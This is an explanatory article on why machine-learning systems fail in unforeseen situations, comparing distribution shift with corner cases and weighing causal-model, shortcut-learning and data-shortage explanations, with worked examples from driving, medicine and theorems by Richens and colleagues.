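# Unforeseen situations in general AI: whether distribution-shift and corner-case failures share a cause, and whether patching can fix them

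## What an unforeseen situation is, and what a common cause would mean

Developers train a machine-learning system to recognise a bus or decide when to brake by collecting many examples with the right answers and adjusting the system until its answers match, instead of writing the rules themselves. An unforeseen situation is one that the examples never or almost never contained. It may be a rare situation that the collection missed, which engineers usually call a corner case, or it may arise because the world changed after the examples were collected, which they usually call distribution shift. Researchers disagree on whether both kinds of failure come from one defect in how such systems model the world. The answer affects whether developers can eliminate the failures by fixing them one at a time, which is also disputed. The dispute matters most for general AI, meaning systems that have to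 work across many tasks and surroundings, because nobody can list beforehand all the situations such a system will encounter.

### What a test score assumes

Each training example pairs an input x (such as a camera image) with a correct answer y (the objects in the image). A loss function measures how wrong the system's answer is on one example, and training adjusts the system's settings to minimize the average loss. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write this average as (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f is the system, ℓ the loss and n the number of examples.

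The developers then measure the system's error on examples they held back from training, which usually come from the same collection as the training examples. The measured error therefore predicts the error in use only if the system meets the same situations in the same proportions. That mix of situations and their frequencies is the *training distribution*, and the procedure doesn't check whether the world will keep matching it.

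### Three kinds of distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of situations in training and the mix in use. The probability of meeting a given input together with a given answer, P(x, y), is the product of P(x), how often the input occurs, and P(y | x), how likely the answer is given that input. It is also the product of P(y) and P(x | y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out the standard classification, which sorts shifts by which factor changes.

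In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but the model should still label a pedestrian as a pedestrian.

In *label shift*, the frequency of each answer changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Suppose an epidemic raises the share of pneumonia among a hospital's X-ray patients from 2% to 20%, and a faint shadow is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in the others. The chance that a patient with the shadow has pneumonia then rises from about 9% to about 56%, and a model that still uses the old odds will miss many pneumonia cases.

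In *concept shift*, or concept drift, the correct answer for a given input changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting news into local and world news, where the same article may or may not count as local depending on where the newspaper is. This is perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because it changes P(y | x), which is what the system was trained to estimate.

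### Corner cases and the long tail

A *corner case* is a rare situation, or a rare combination of conditions, on which a system is likely to fail. "Edge case" means the same thing, and *A-Eye* (2022) uses the two terms side by side. Writers on driverless cars long defined corner cases by listing examples. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, point out that one such list counts traffic jams as an anomaly, although some existing driving systems operate only in traffic jams. They instead define a corner case as an input and answer whose probability in the training data is close to zero. It may be a new object on an ordinary road, such as an unfamiliar animal, or a change to the whole image, such as fog over a scene whose objects are all of known kinds.

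Under this definition, a situation stops being a corner case as soon as developers add it to the training data. This makes corner cases easier to measure, but a system can still fail in situations it was trained on, so the definition should include likelihood of failure as well as rarity.

Corner cases matter because there are many kinds of them. The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in a book excerpt in Nautilus, calls a distribution long-tailed when it has events that are "extremely rare individually but remain significant overall". The *long tail* of driving includes overturned trailers, loose horses and traffic lights on the backs of lorries. Most drivers never meet any particular one of these, but a large fleet may meet one like them every day.

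### One failure under two names

Suppose a driving model makes mistakes on 1% of scenes in clear weather and 40% of scenes in snow. Snow appeared in 0.1% of its training scenes. Its owner then deploys it in a city where 40% of scenes have snow.

| | Training mix | Snowy city |
|---|---|---|
| Share of snow scenes | 0.1% | 40% |
| Errors in clear weather | 99.9% × 1% = 0.999% | 60% × 1% = 0.6% |
| Errors in snow | 0.1% × 40% = 0.04% | 40% × 40% = 16% |
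| Overall error | 1.04% | 16.6% |

A corner case and a distribution shift can be the same failure, counted with different weights. In the training mix, about ten of 10,000 test scenes have snow, and the model gets four of those wrong. An engineer who has only this mix to go by could easily miss those four among a hundred errors in clear weather. If she notices them, she will report a corner case. Her colleague in the snowy city will report a severe distribution shift, although the model is the same and fails on the same kind of scene. If the developers reduced the snow error to 1%, the overall error would be 1% in both places, but hardly anyone would notice the improvement in the training mix.

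The arithmetic holds generally. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) proves that, for a fixed model and two groups of cases, the change in overall error equals the change in the worse group's share times the gap between the groups' errors. In the snowy city that is 0.399 × 0.39, or 15.6 percentage points. Another theorem in the paper suggests one reason the snow error might be so high. It applies when a feature, called a shortcut, agrees with the right answer in the common group but contradicts it in the rare one. If a system minimises average error, the gap between the groups' errors grows or stays the same as the rare group becomes rarer in training. In the snow example, halving the snow error to 20% would lower the average training error no more than cutting the clear-weather error from 1% to 0.98%.

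The calculation assumes that snow scenes in the city resemble those in training. *ProME* (2026) describes this pure case, in which the groups' proportions change but the groups themselves do not. Real conditions are messier. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and then tested them, without any adjustment, in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Compared with clear weather, mean average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms, fell by 16–24% in snow, 50–63% at night and almost nothing in fog.

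The snow figure is an average of very unequal losses, which were at most 0.5% for cars and 45–66% for buses. The training images held 139,549 cars and only 2,732 buses, and across the four types of object in the study (cars, people, trucks and buses), the rarer a type was in training, the larger its loss in snow. By these numbers, the corner case is a bus in snow, because the detectors had hardly any trouble with cars in snow. However, the snow images came from a different collection than the clear ones and contained just 68 buses, so the figures mix the effect of weather with that of unfamiliar streets and vehicles. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026), a study of lidar (laser ranging), reports that detection can even improve with heavier snowfall. It attributes performance mainly to the complexity of the objects, so a failure named after a condition such as snow may have another cause.

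### Where the two come apart

Corner cases and distribution shift coincide when moving to a new place changes only how often each kind of scene appears, but not when the correct answer changes. Suppose a city bans right turns on red, and such turns make up 5% of a car's scenes. The model learned from thousands of these junctions and handled them correctly. On the day of the ban it gets all of them wrong, and its error rate rises by 5 percentage points. These scenes were common in the training data, so the developers did not miss a rare case. More recordings from before the ban would only reinforce the old rule.

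Whether the right answer has changed depends on what the input includes. If the model received the current traffic code along with the camera image, the right answer for each complete input would stay the same, and the ban would just be a new input. The same is true of the newspaper if its location is part of the input. This matters for the wider dispute because a system that could read the new code and work out its consequences would need no new examples of junctions.

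Training examples can also leave the right action undetermined. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a robot that learned to make coffee on a surface that was always free of clutter. If there is now a vase on the surface, the training data don't determine whether breaking it would be good, bad or neutral. Reweighting the examples would not help, because none of them includes a vase.

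Conversely, a system can fail on a corner case without any distribution shift. A fleet that encountered a million scenes a day in exactly the training mix would still make 400 errors a day in snow. Plaut distinguishes such failures from those due to distribution shift because they were already present in training and went unnoticed because they were rare. Some supposed corner cases are not rare in the data. Schmidt and colleagues observe that a pedestrian who jumps out from behind a parked car is a known danger. The scene is hard because the view is blocked and there is little time to react.

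### Patches, and how to tell whether a cause is common

A *patch* is a change aimed at known failing cases. For the snow failure, developers might add ten thousand snow scenes to the training data, write a rule that halves the car's speed on a white road, or forbid the car to drive in snow. Forbidding it leaves the model unchanged, and such restrictions are normal practice. Schmidt and colleagues write that current driving systems work reliably only in particular weather, on particular road types and in mapped areas. They think sorting corner cases by example and addressing each one individually doesn't scale. Whether they are right depends largely on how many failures each patch removes.

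A *common cause* is one defect whose repair would remove many failures, including ones that nobody used in making the repair. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asserts in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* that there is one. He argues that neural networks fail on inputs far enough from their training examples because they are bad at acquiring general abstractions, and that "distribution shift" is a newer name for the same trouble with outliers. The snow arithmetic supports treating the two as the same problem, at least for some failures, but it does not establish a single defect. Snow, an overturned trailer and an altered word problem may all be rare and still cause failures for unrelated reasons. Three tests would help to decide whether such failures share a cause.

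One is whether a repair also removes failures it was not aimed at. Developers who have added snow scenes to the training data can test the model on sand-covered roads. If it has improved there too, snow and sand probably shared a defect, provided the developers chose the sand test in advance and the extra training did not just make the model better at everything. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 learning methods on 12 data sets, and found that the methods protected small groups against some types of shift but not others. This is only weak evidence against a single cause, since a method that never addressed the cause may also fail to carry over.

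It also matters what counts as a single repair. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, retraining 0.016% of a model's parameters raised accuracy on the worst-off group from 47.9% to 72.6%, on average across five data sets. But the procedure ran separately on each data set. Its success on all five is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of a common cause than a single change that carries over from the first data set to the other four.

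Another test is whether separately built systems go wrong on the same inputs and in the same way. If they do, the errors probably share a cause. Language models often do this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between accurate models even when the companies differed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three models had a mean correlation of 0.77, compared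 with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

The shared factor, however, could be overlapping training text or a wrong option that would tempt anyone, rather than a defect in how the models learn. For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one model answered correctly. Exam questions are also a poor substitute for rare situations. Better evidence of a common cause would be that the systems that fail most on rare cases also fail most under distribution shift, after adjusting for overall accuracy.

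The remaining test is whether inspecting the model reveals the same internal defect behind different failures. *Corner Cases in Data-Driven Automated Driving* (2023) uses this approach, sorting the causes of corner cases by interpreting the neural network. In the snow example, researchers might discover that the model finds the road by its dark colour. To show that this dependence is a common cause, they would have to alter that part of the network and see the errors on snow, sand and pale concrete all decrease.

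Researchers hold five main views on these questions. Some think learning systems lack a causal model of the world, which would cover the effects of intervening in it, and that this lack makes them fail both in rare cases and when conditions change. Others blame training, which they say favours shortcuts that predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A third, more hopeful group attributes failures in rare cases to a shortage of data, and thinks more recorded or simulated examples can fix it. A fourth group disagrees with all three and holds that the failures have several separate causes that need separate remedies. Plaut and others expect surprises to continue in any case, and want systems that recognise an unfamiliar situation and then act cautiously or ask for help.

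## The view that learning systems lack a causal model of the world

On one view, learning systems fail for the same reason in rare situations and when conditions change. They have learned which things usually go together, but they have no model of what causes what. The idea began as part of a broader complaint that AI systems lack common sense. In 2024, two researchers at Google DeepMind proved that an agent cannot do well under a wide enough range of shifts unless it has learned an approximate causal model. Their theorem is the best support for the view, but it does not rule out failures with other causes.

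### Why more facts did not produce common sense

In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, the computer scientists Brachman and Levesque (2021) start from what AI researchers call brittleness, the tendency of a program to fail on problems just outside its expertise. The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules that engineers had collected from human specialists, were known for this problem. The engineers had not thought to include common knowledge, such as that dead people stay dead or that you have to be near an object to pick it up, and the programs failed on edge cases partly because they lacked such facts. Brachman and Levesque find the same brittleness in systems that learn from large amounts of data, including self-driving cars.

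The obvious remedy was to write the missing facts down. Cyc, the longest-running project in AI, has collected millions of them, and by 2019 had more than 1,100 procedures for reasoning with them. Other researchers wrote formal theories of time, plans and everyday physics. Brachman and Levesque expect this work to be useful, but point out that none of it produced a system that regularly shows common sense. Adding facts is a form of patching, and by their account decades of it did not produce a general ability.

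Brachman and Levesque don't think a lack of facts was ever the main problem. They define common sense as the ability to use everyday experience effectively in pursuit of practical goals. A program like Cyc works more like a calculator, because a user chooses the question, supplies the context and decides what to do with the answer. Someone driving to work has to do all of this alone. Most of the drive is routine and takes little thought, but if a mattress turns up in the lane, she has a second or two to notice that the routine no longer applies, recall something useful about mattresses, and act. Brachman and Levesque think handling such moments is one of the main purposes of common sense, and that self-driving cars make silly mistakes because they have nothing to fall back on when the routine fails. On this account, adding separate rules for mattresses, ladders and loose horses would not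 help with the next strange object.

The argument is mostly historical and isn't conclusive, because a method that failed for decades may have needed more knowledge, or knowledge learned from experience instead of typed in. The argument also doesn't single out causal models. Brachman and Levesque list causality as one of several subjects that common sense has to cover, along with the physical world, other agents and time. They also want an architecture that applies the right knowledge at the right moment. A car with a perfect causal model could still hit the mattress if it didn't consult the model in time.

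### What a causal model adds

The case for causal models in particular rests on their ability to predict the effects of changes. A statistical model gives the probabilities of things occurring together, while a causal model also gives the probabilities that would hold if someone changed one of them from outside. Researchers call such a change an *intervention* and write do(X = 1) for setting X to 1 regardless of its usual causes.

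In the hospital example, about 9% of patients with a faint shadow had pneumonia before the epidemic. That figure would be the same whether pneumonia causes the shadow or the shadow causes pneumonia. Suppose shadows then become more common. If pneumonia causes them, the likely reason is an epidemic, and the chance that a patient with a shadow has pneumonia rises to 56%. If the shadow causes pneumonia, the chance stays at 9%, because the shadow leads to pneumonia at the same rate however many patients have one. A system that has learned only the old frequencies cannot tell which answer is right. More records from before the epidemic would not help, since they fit both causal directions.

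A causal model could also help with corner cases, because it consists of parts that a system can learn separately. It is usually a graph with arrows from causes to effects, plus a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of any complete situation. If a driving scene has 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible scenes, most of which will never occur in training. But if no feature has more than three direct causes, the tables together need at most 20 × 8 = 160 probabilities, and a system might estimate most of those from ordinary scenes. It could then work out what to expect of a bus in snow from what it had learned about buses and about snow.

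This would also explain why patching seems endless. An intervention replaces one table and leaves the others valid, so after a change in the world, a system with the right tables would need only one small repair, which would hold in every situation where that table matters. A system that has learned whole scenes has to relearn each scene the change affects. Its developers would see a long list of seemingly unrelated failures and fix them one at a time.

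### Why an agent that copes with shifts must have learned a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent needs a causal model to cope with a sufficiently large set of shifts. Deep learning had suggested that some other inductive bias (whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data) might be enough, because it has produced systems that adapt to many tasks although nobody built causal models into them. The proof rules this out for agents that must handle such a set of shifts.

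An agent here is anything that makes decisions to maximize some measurable benefit, or utility. A classifier counts, with low loss as its utility. The agent's *regret* is the utility it can expect to lose by not following the best possible policy. If the best policy would get 0.80 on average and the agent gets 0.75, its regret is 0.05. Richens and Everitt represent a shift as an intervention on the environment. They allow any intervention that changes a variable by a rule referring only to that variable, such as fixing its value, adding three to it or swapping yes for no, as well as random mixtures of these. The agent receives a description of the shift but cannot retrain.

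If an agent has zero regret under all these shifts, then in almost every environment an observer who knows the utility function can work out the causal graph of the variables that affect the utility, and their probabilities, from the agent's decisions alone. The exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes how widely the utility varies but never its average. If the regret is small but not zero, the observer gets an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links.

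The proof treats the agent's decisions as bets. Let X be 1 if a bridge is below freezing, and let Y be 1 if there is ice on it. The agent sees neither and bets on Y, winning 1 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. The observer tells it that a crew will salt the bridge with probability q, which forces Y to 0, and will otherwise chill the bridge, which sets X to 1. The chance of ice is then

(1 − q) × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)).

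When q is 0, the agent bets on ice. The observer raises q until the agent stops. An agent with no regret stops exactly when the chance of ice falls to one half. If that happens at q = 0.375, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

Two more rounds complete the model. In the first, the crew warms the bridge (X = 0) and the agent bets against ice. The observer therefore offers to ice the bridge artificially with probability q, and the agent changes its bet at q = 0.444. The chance of ice is q + (1 − q)p, where p is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)). The agent switches when this chance is one half, so p must be 0.1. Temperature must therefore affect ice, because the chance of ice is 0.8 when the bridge is below freezing. In the last round, the crew leaves the temperature alone and salts the bridge with probability q. If the agent stops betting on ice at q = 0.2, ice normally forms 0.5 / (1 − 0.2)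 = 62.5% of the time. Provided that nothing else affects both temperature and ice, the bridge must be below freezing 75% of the time, because 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625. The observer has learned this from the agent's bets on ice, although the agent never saw the temperature or bet on it.

With a regret of up to 0.05, the agent might change its first bet anywhere between q = 0.344 and q = 0.406, and the observer's estimate of 0.8 could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. Halving the regret roughly halves the range. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

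Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can find a good policy for any of these shifts. Learning to adapt well to such shifts is therefore equivalent to learning a causal model, whatever the architecture or training. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. She can't prescribe at random to see what happens, so she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases affect symptoms. A medical AI that did equally well across all such moves would need to have learned the same relations. One that hasn't learned them will do badly on some new ward, even if its test scores on the old ward are excellent.

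### Why a capable agent may still miss rare events

Richens and Everitt vary the environment and keep the goal fixed. A general agent must also pursue many different goals in one environment, and Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a similar result for this ability in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent fully observes the current one. Each action leads from the current state to the next with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. The failure rate, d, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If the best agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with d = 0.1 achieves it at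 least 72% of the time.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show that an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

The bound shrinks as the goals get longer or the agent fails less often. An agent that can pursue long enough goals must therefore have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, even if it fails quite often.

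The proof again uses bets. The observer asks the agent to try the same action many times, and to commit beforehand to either at most r successes or more than r. A good agent picks whichever is more likely. As r rises from zero, the agent's choice switches from "more than r" to "at most r" near the median number of successes. A switch at r = 30 in 100 attempts implies that P is about 0.3.

For rare events, this guarantee is weak. With n = 101 and d = 0.1, a transition with a probability of 0.01 has an error bound of √(0.0198 / 90), or about 0.015. The bound is larger than the probability, so an estimate of zero would satisfy it.

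| Probability of the transition | Error bound (n = 101, d = 0.1) | Bound divided by probability | Goal depth at which the bound equals the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 | about 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.45 | about 21 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.5 | about 220 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 15 | about 22,000 |

The required depth is inversely proportional to the event's probability. For an event with a one-in-a-million chance, the theorem guarantees nothing better than an estimate of zero unless the agent can handle goals with more than two million steps.

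An agent could treat a rare transition as impossible without losing any of these bets. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, counts two sub-goals for each attempt and one for the opening choice, so a goal of depth 101 allows 50 attempts. A transition with a probability of 0.01 has about a 60% chance of never occurring in 50 attempts. An agent that treated it as impossible would choose "at most r" for every r from zero up, which is the best choice each time. Other goals might expose the mistake.

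Richens and colleagues accept this consequence. They write that an agent with limited foresight or some failures needs only a sparse model of the more common transitions. In their experiments, they trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then recovered world models from them. The models' average error was low and fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, even though the agents failed completely on some goals at every depth tested.

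The theorem allows a system to have a good model of the world and still fail in corner cases. If a car that has driven well for years mishandles an overturned trailer, its model may simply not cover overturned trailers, so the failure doesn't prove that the car lacks a model. Adding overturned trailers to the model would then be the right repair, but there would be no reason to expect it to help with loose horses. The guarantee also doesn't account for the severity of failures. A crash with a probability of 0.0001 lowers the success rate of an otherwise perfect plan from 100% to 99.99%, whether it dents a bumper or kills someone.

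Later versions of the theorem assume less about the agent, so they guarantee less about rare cases. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average over many goals, and obtains a model that is accurate on average. Being completely wrong about one transition in a thousand would raise that average error by only 0.001. Nayebi also observes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states its goals never test. Cifuentes extends the result to agents that cannot see the full state but whose goals still refer to it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and all states looked alike, an optimal agent would need no model of the environment. Similarly, an agent would not need to tell wet tarmac from black ice if the two looked the same to its camera and its goals concerned only the camera image.

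An agent concerned only with its next step doesn't need a model of the world. Richens and colleagues prove that observing an agent that is optimal at such immediate goals reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. The agent can choose well by ranking actions by how likely they are to work, without knowing the actual probabilities.

Even a complete table of transitions is less than a full causal model. If temperature and ice change together from one moment to the next, the table gives the probability of each combination but generally does not show which of the two affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. An agent could therefore handle many goals in its own environment and still fail after a shift. Nayebi adds that the table does not show what would have happened in a particular case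 if the agent had acted differently. Suppose braking and swerving each avoid a collision half the time. The table would be the same whether they succeed on the same occasions or on opposite ones, but an engineer would need to know which is true to tell whether braking would have prevented a crash in which the car swerved.

### From the theorems to real failures

The theorem on shifts assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt defend this on the grounds that known shifts are easier to handle than unknown ones, so an agent that needs some knowledge for known shifts also needs it for unknown ones. That is correct, but it shows only that a causal model is necessary, not that it would prevent the failures. Suppose an agent knows that a chilled bridge has ice with probability 0.8, but doesn't know that a crew now salts the bridge 60% of the time, which lowers the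 probability to 0.32. Even with a perfect causal model, the agent still bets on ice and wins 32% of the time, when betting against ice would win 68%, so its regret is 0.36.

The main criticism of the theorem's set-up in *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI alignment research), is that the agent receives the intervention directly, as if through a sense organ outside the world. A real agent is rarely told that it faces an unforeseen situation, and has to detect changes with senses that are themselves part of the world. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) offers a partial answer. Its agent keeps probabilities both for the current state of the world and for which shift has taken place, and uses both to plan. Presumably this helps only with shifts that the designers, or the agent's own learning, have allowed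 for.

Some shifts are not interventions. Richens and Everitt give two examples, which are selection bias, as when a hospital starts to X-ray only patients who are already coughing, and the addition of new variables to the environment. The coffee robot that had never encountered a vase faces the second kind of shift, since a causal model of cups, coffee and surfaces does not include vases. Neither example refutes the theorem, which requires only that the agent cope at least with interventions. But many corner cases involve a new kind of object, and a correct causal model of the old objects would not be enough to deal with them.

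The 2024 theorem also excluded tasks in which the agent's decisions change the environment that determines its utility, which ruled out most of robotics and driving. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved that the conclusion still holds for these tasks, including that of a factory robot that moves around and transforms products.

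It is less clear what it means for an agent to have a model. The Alignment Forum post calls the phrase "world model" misleading, because the theorem concerns only behaviour. An observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, but the agent may have no separate part that represents the world and that it consults. Richens and colleagues concede that their own theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information but doesn't settle whether the agent uses it to plan. This is a serious problem for the diagnosis. If having a causal model means only that someone could reconstruct one from good behaviour, then failing under a shift and lacking a causal model are nearly the same fact, and the lack can't explain the failure. For the missing model to be a common cause in the useful sense, researchers would have to be able to find or install one in the system, and many failures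 would have to disappear as a result. Behaviour on one task is also a poor guide to what a system has learned, since a system can predict planetary orbits accurately without having learned the law of gravity.

A missing causal model also isn't necessarily a single defect. In the theorem, the model is a collection of tables, and any of them can be wrong while the rest are right. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts will have learned a less complete model. Two failures might therefore come from errors in different tables, and repairing one table wouldn't fix the other failure. Proponents of the view can still argue that both errors result from a training method that doesn't reliably discover causal relations. But that is a claim about how systems learn, and the theorems apply to agents regardless of how they learned.

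The claim that a causal model needs only small repairs is easier to test. In 2020 Bengio and colleagues conjectured that, among all models that fit the original data, the true causal one would adapt fastest to an intervention, because it would have the fewest parts to change. Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, examined the simplest case, a cause X and an effect Y that can each take K values. The causal model has a table of probabilities for X and another for Y given X. The anticausal model reverses the direction, with a table for Y and another for X given Y. Both models fit the original data perfectly, then learn from new examples one at a time.

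The conjecture is right when the intervention changes the cause. With K = 20, the causal model then has to adjust 20 numbers and the anticausal model 420. Le Priol and colleagues proved that the squared distance between the old and new settings is at least 20 times as great for the anticausal model, and in their simulations it adapted more slowly. When the intervention changes the effect and cuts its link to the cause, the anticausal model can adapt faster. It did so in one set of 100 simulated cases, where it also started closer to its target. In another set, where most probabilities in the tables were close to zero, neither model had a consistent advantage.

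In the first set of simulations, the causal model was still faster on average across both kinds of intervention, so the conjecture has some support. The finding doesn't contradict Richens and Everitt, whose agent has to act well without retraining. But it does weaken the argument about patching, because after some changes a system with the right causal model may need more new examples to recover than one that has cause and effect reversed.

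## The view that training favours shortcuts

A different explanation is that training can select the wrong features. Several features of a scene usually agree in the training data, and the system learns to rely on whichever is easiest to use or predicts best. When the features later disagree, in a single odd scene or across a whole city, a system that relies on the wrong one makes mistakes, even though it may have been capable of using the right one. Experiments have shown this in robots and small language models. In most of them, however, the researchers set up the shortcut themselves, so the results don't show what share of ordinary failures shortcuts explain.

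### Three versions of the idea from 2020

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a rule that works on test examples from the same source as the training examples but fails on others. For example, a network may recognise cows in pastures but miss a cow on a beach because it has learned to detect the grass. Another network diagnosed pneumonia from the X-rays of several hospitals but did poorly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine this with that hospital's pneumonia rate.

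They also trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated them in at least three ways, by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the intended feature.

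Which rule is easiest depends on the learner. A convolutional network, which detects the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have learned the position shortcut. With the usual loss function for classification, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual training methods tend to produce simple functions. Geirhos and colleagues claim that deep networks always learn the easiest solution, but this is close to true by definition unless someone can say beforehand which solution is easiest. They list what makes a solution easy as an open question.

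D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, made the idea more precise. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out examples. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, when nearly everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits both β = 0.6 with D = 2 and β = 0.15 with D = 20. In the standard epidemic model, the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD, which gives 1.5% for the first pair and 30% for the second. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, so the forecast depends on where the fitting procedure started.

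The same thing happens with real data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different selection of near-duplicate genetic variants. The models performed about equally well on British people, but their performance varied much more on people of other backgrounds. A model's rank in one group correlated only weakly (0.135) with its rank in the other.

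They distinguish underspecification from *structural* failure, in which the shortcut does improve predictions during training. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have used information that wasn't in the image, so the most accurate model had to use them. If a failure is structural, two models trained in the same way should fail in the same way, whereas underspecification makes them fail differently. This complicates one test for a common cause, whether separately built systems make the same mistakes. Different mistakes may still share a cause, because one underspecified procedure can produce different failures each time it runs.

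Also in 2020, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong applied a similar idea to goals, under the name *model splintering*. A concept can work well in one imperfect model of the world and become ambiguous in a more detailed one. Suppose a robot has to collect red objects in a factory where every red object is a smooth cube and every blue object is a furry egg. Collecting the red objects, the smooth ones or the cubes is the same task until a furry red egg arrives. Armstrong traced most problems in AI safety to model splintering, but cautioned that it isn't necessarily a good sign when an idea seems to fit everything. Splintering can also be harder to repair than a shortcut. A star in the wrong corner is clearly still a star, but somebody has to decide whether the robot should collect the red egg, and more examples of cubes and blue eggs won't settle that.

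### A model with one stable signal and one shortcut

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) uses a model simple enough to solve exactly to show that learning a shortcut and failing because of it are separate events. A system that has learned a shortcut therefore may not fail, and a failure after a shift may have another cause.

The right answer Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The system receives two signals, each +1 or −1. The stable signal Z equals Y with probability (1 + γ)/2 in every setting. The shortcut S equals Y with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and ρ differs between settings. γ and ρ are the signals' correlations with Y, so a signal is always right at 1, right half the time at 0 and always wrong at −1. The signals' errors are independent. The system multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results and answers with the sign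 of the total. If both weights are positive and the signals disagree, its answer matches the signal with the larger weight.

Suppose that in training the stable signal's correlation with the label, γ, is 0.6 and the shortcut's, ρ, is 0.9. The stable signal is then right 80% of the time and the shortcut 95%. The shortcut alone is right on 19% of the training examples (0.2 × 0.95) and the stable signal alone on 4% (0.8 × 0.05), so they disagree on 23%. A system that minimises its training errors will therefore follow the shortcut whenever the two disagree. Li proves that logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, a standard method, does the same whenever the shortcut's correlation in training exceeds the stable signal's.

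More examples from the same mix only make the system more likely to pick the shortcut. If it picks whichever signal made fewer errors in training, it will pick the shortcut with a probability of at least 89% after 200 examples and at least 99.6% after 500. Whether this does harm depends on where the system is used.

| | Training (ρ = 0.9) | Use (ρ = 0.7) | Use (ρ = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors if the system follows the stable signal | 20% | 20% | 20% |
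| Errors if it follows the shortcut | 5% | 15% | 60% |
| Cases where only the stable signal is right | 4% | 12% | 48% |
| Cases where only the shortcut is right | 19% | 17% | 8% |

When ρ falls to 0.7, the system's error rate triples. A system that had learned the stable signal would have done even worse, though an engineer who discovered the shortcut would probably blame it for the errors. When ρ falls to −0.2, the system is wrong more than half the time. Compared with following the stable signal, following the shortcut adds (γ − ρ)/2 to the error rate, so it does harm only where ρ is below γ.

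Reliance on the shortcut S is a single defect that can look like a corner case or like distribution shift, as in the snow scenes. The shortcut is wrong and the stable signal is right in 4% of cases in training and 48% in the last setting.

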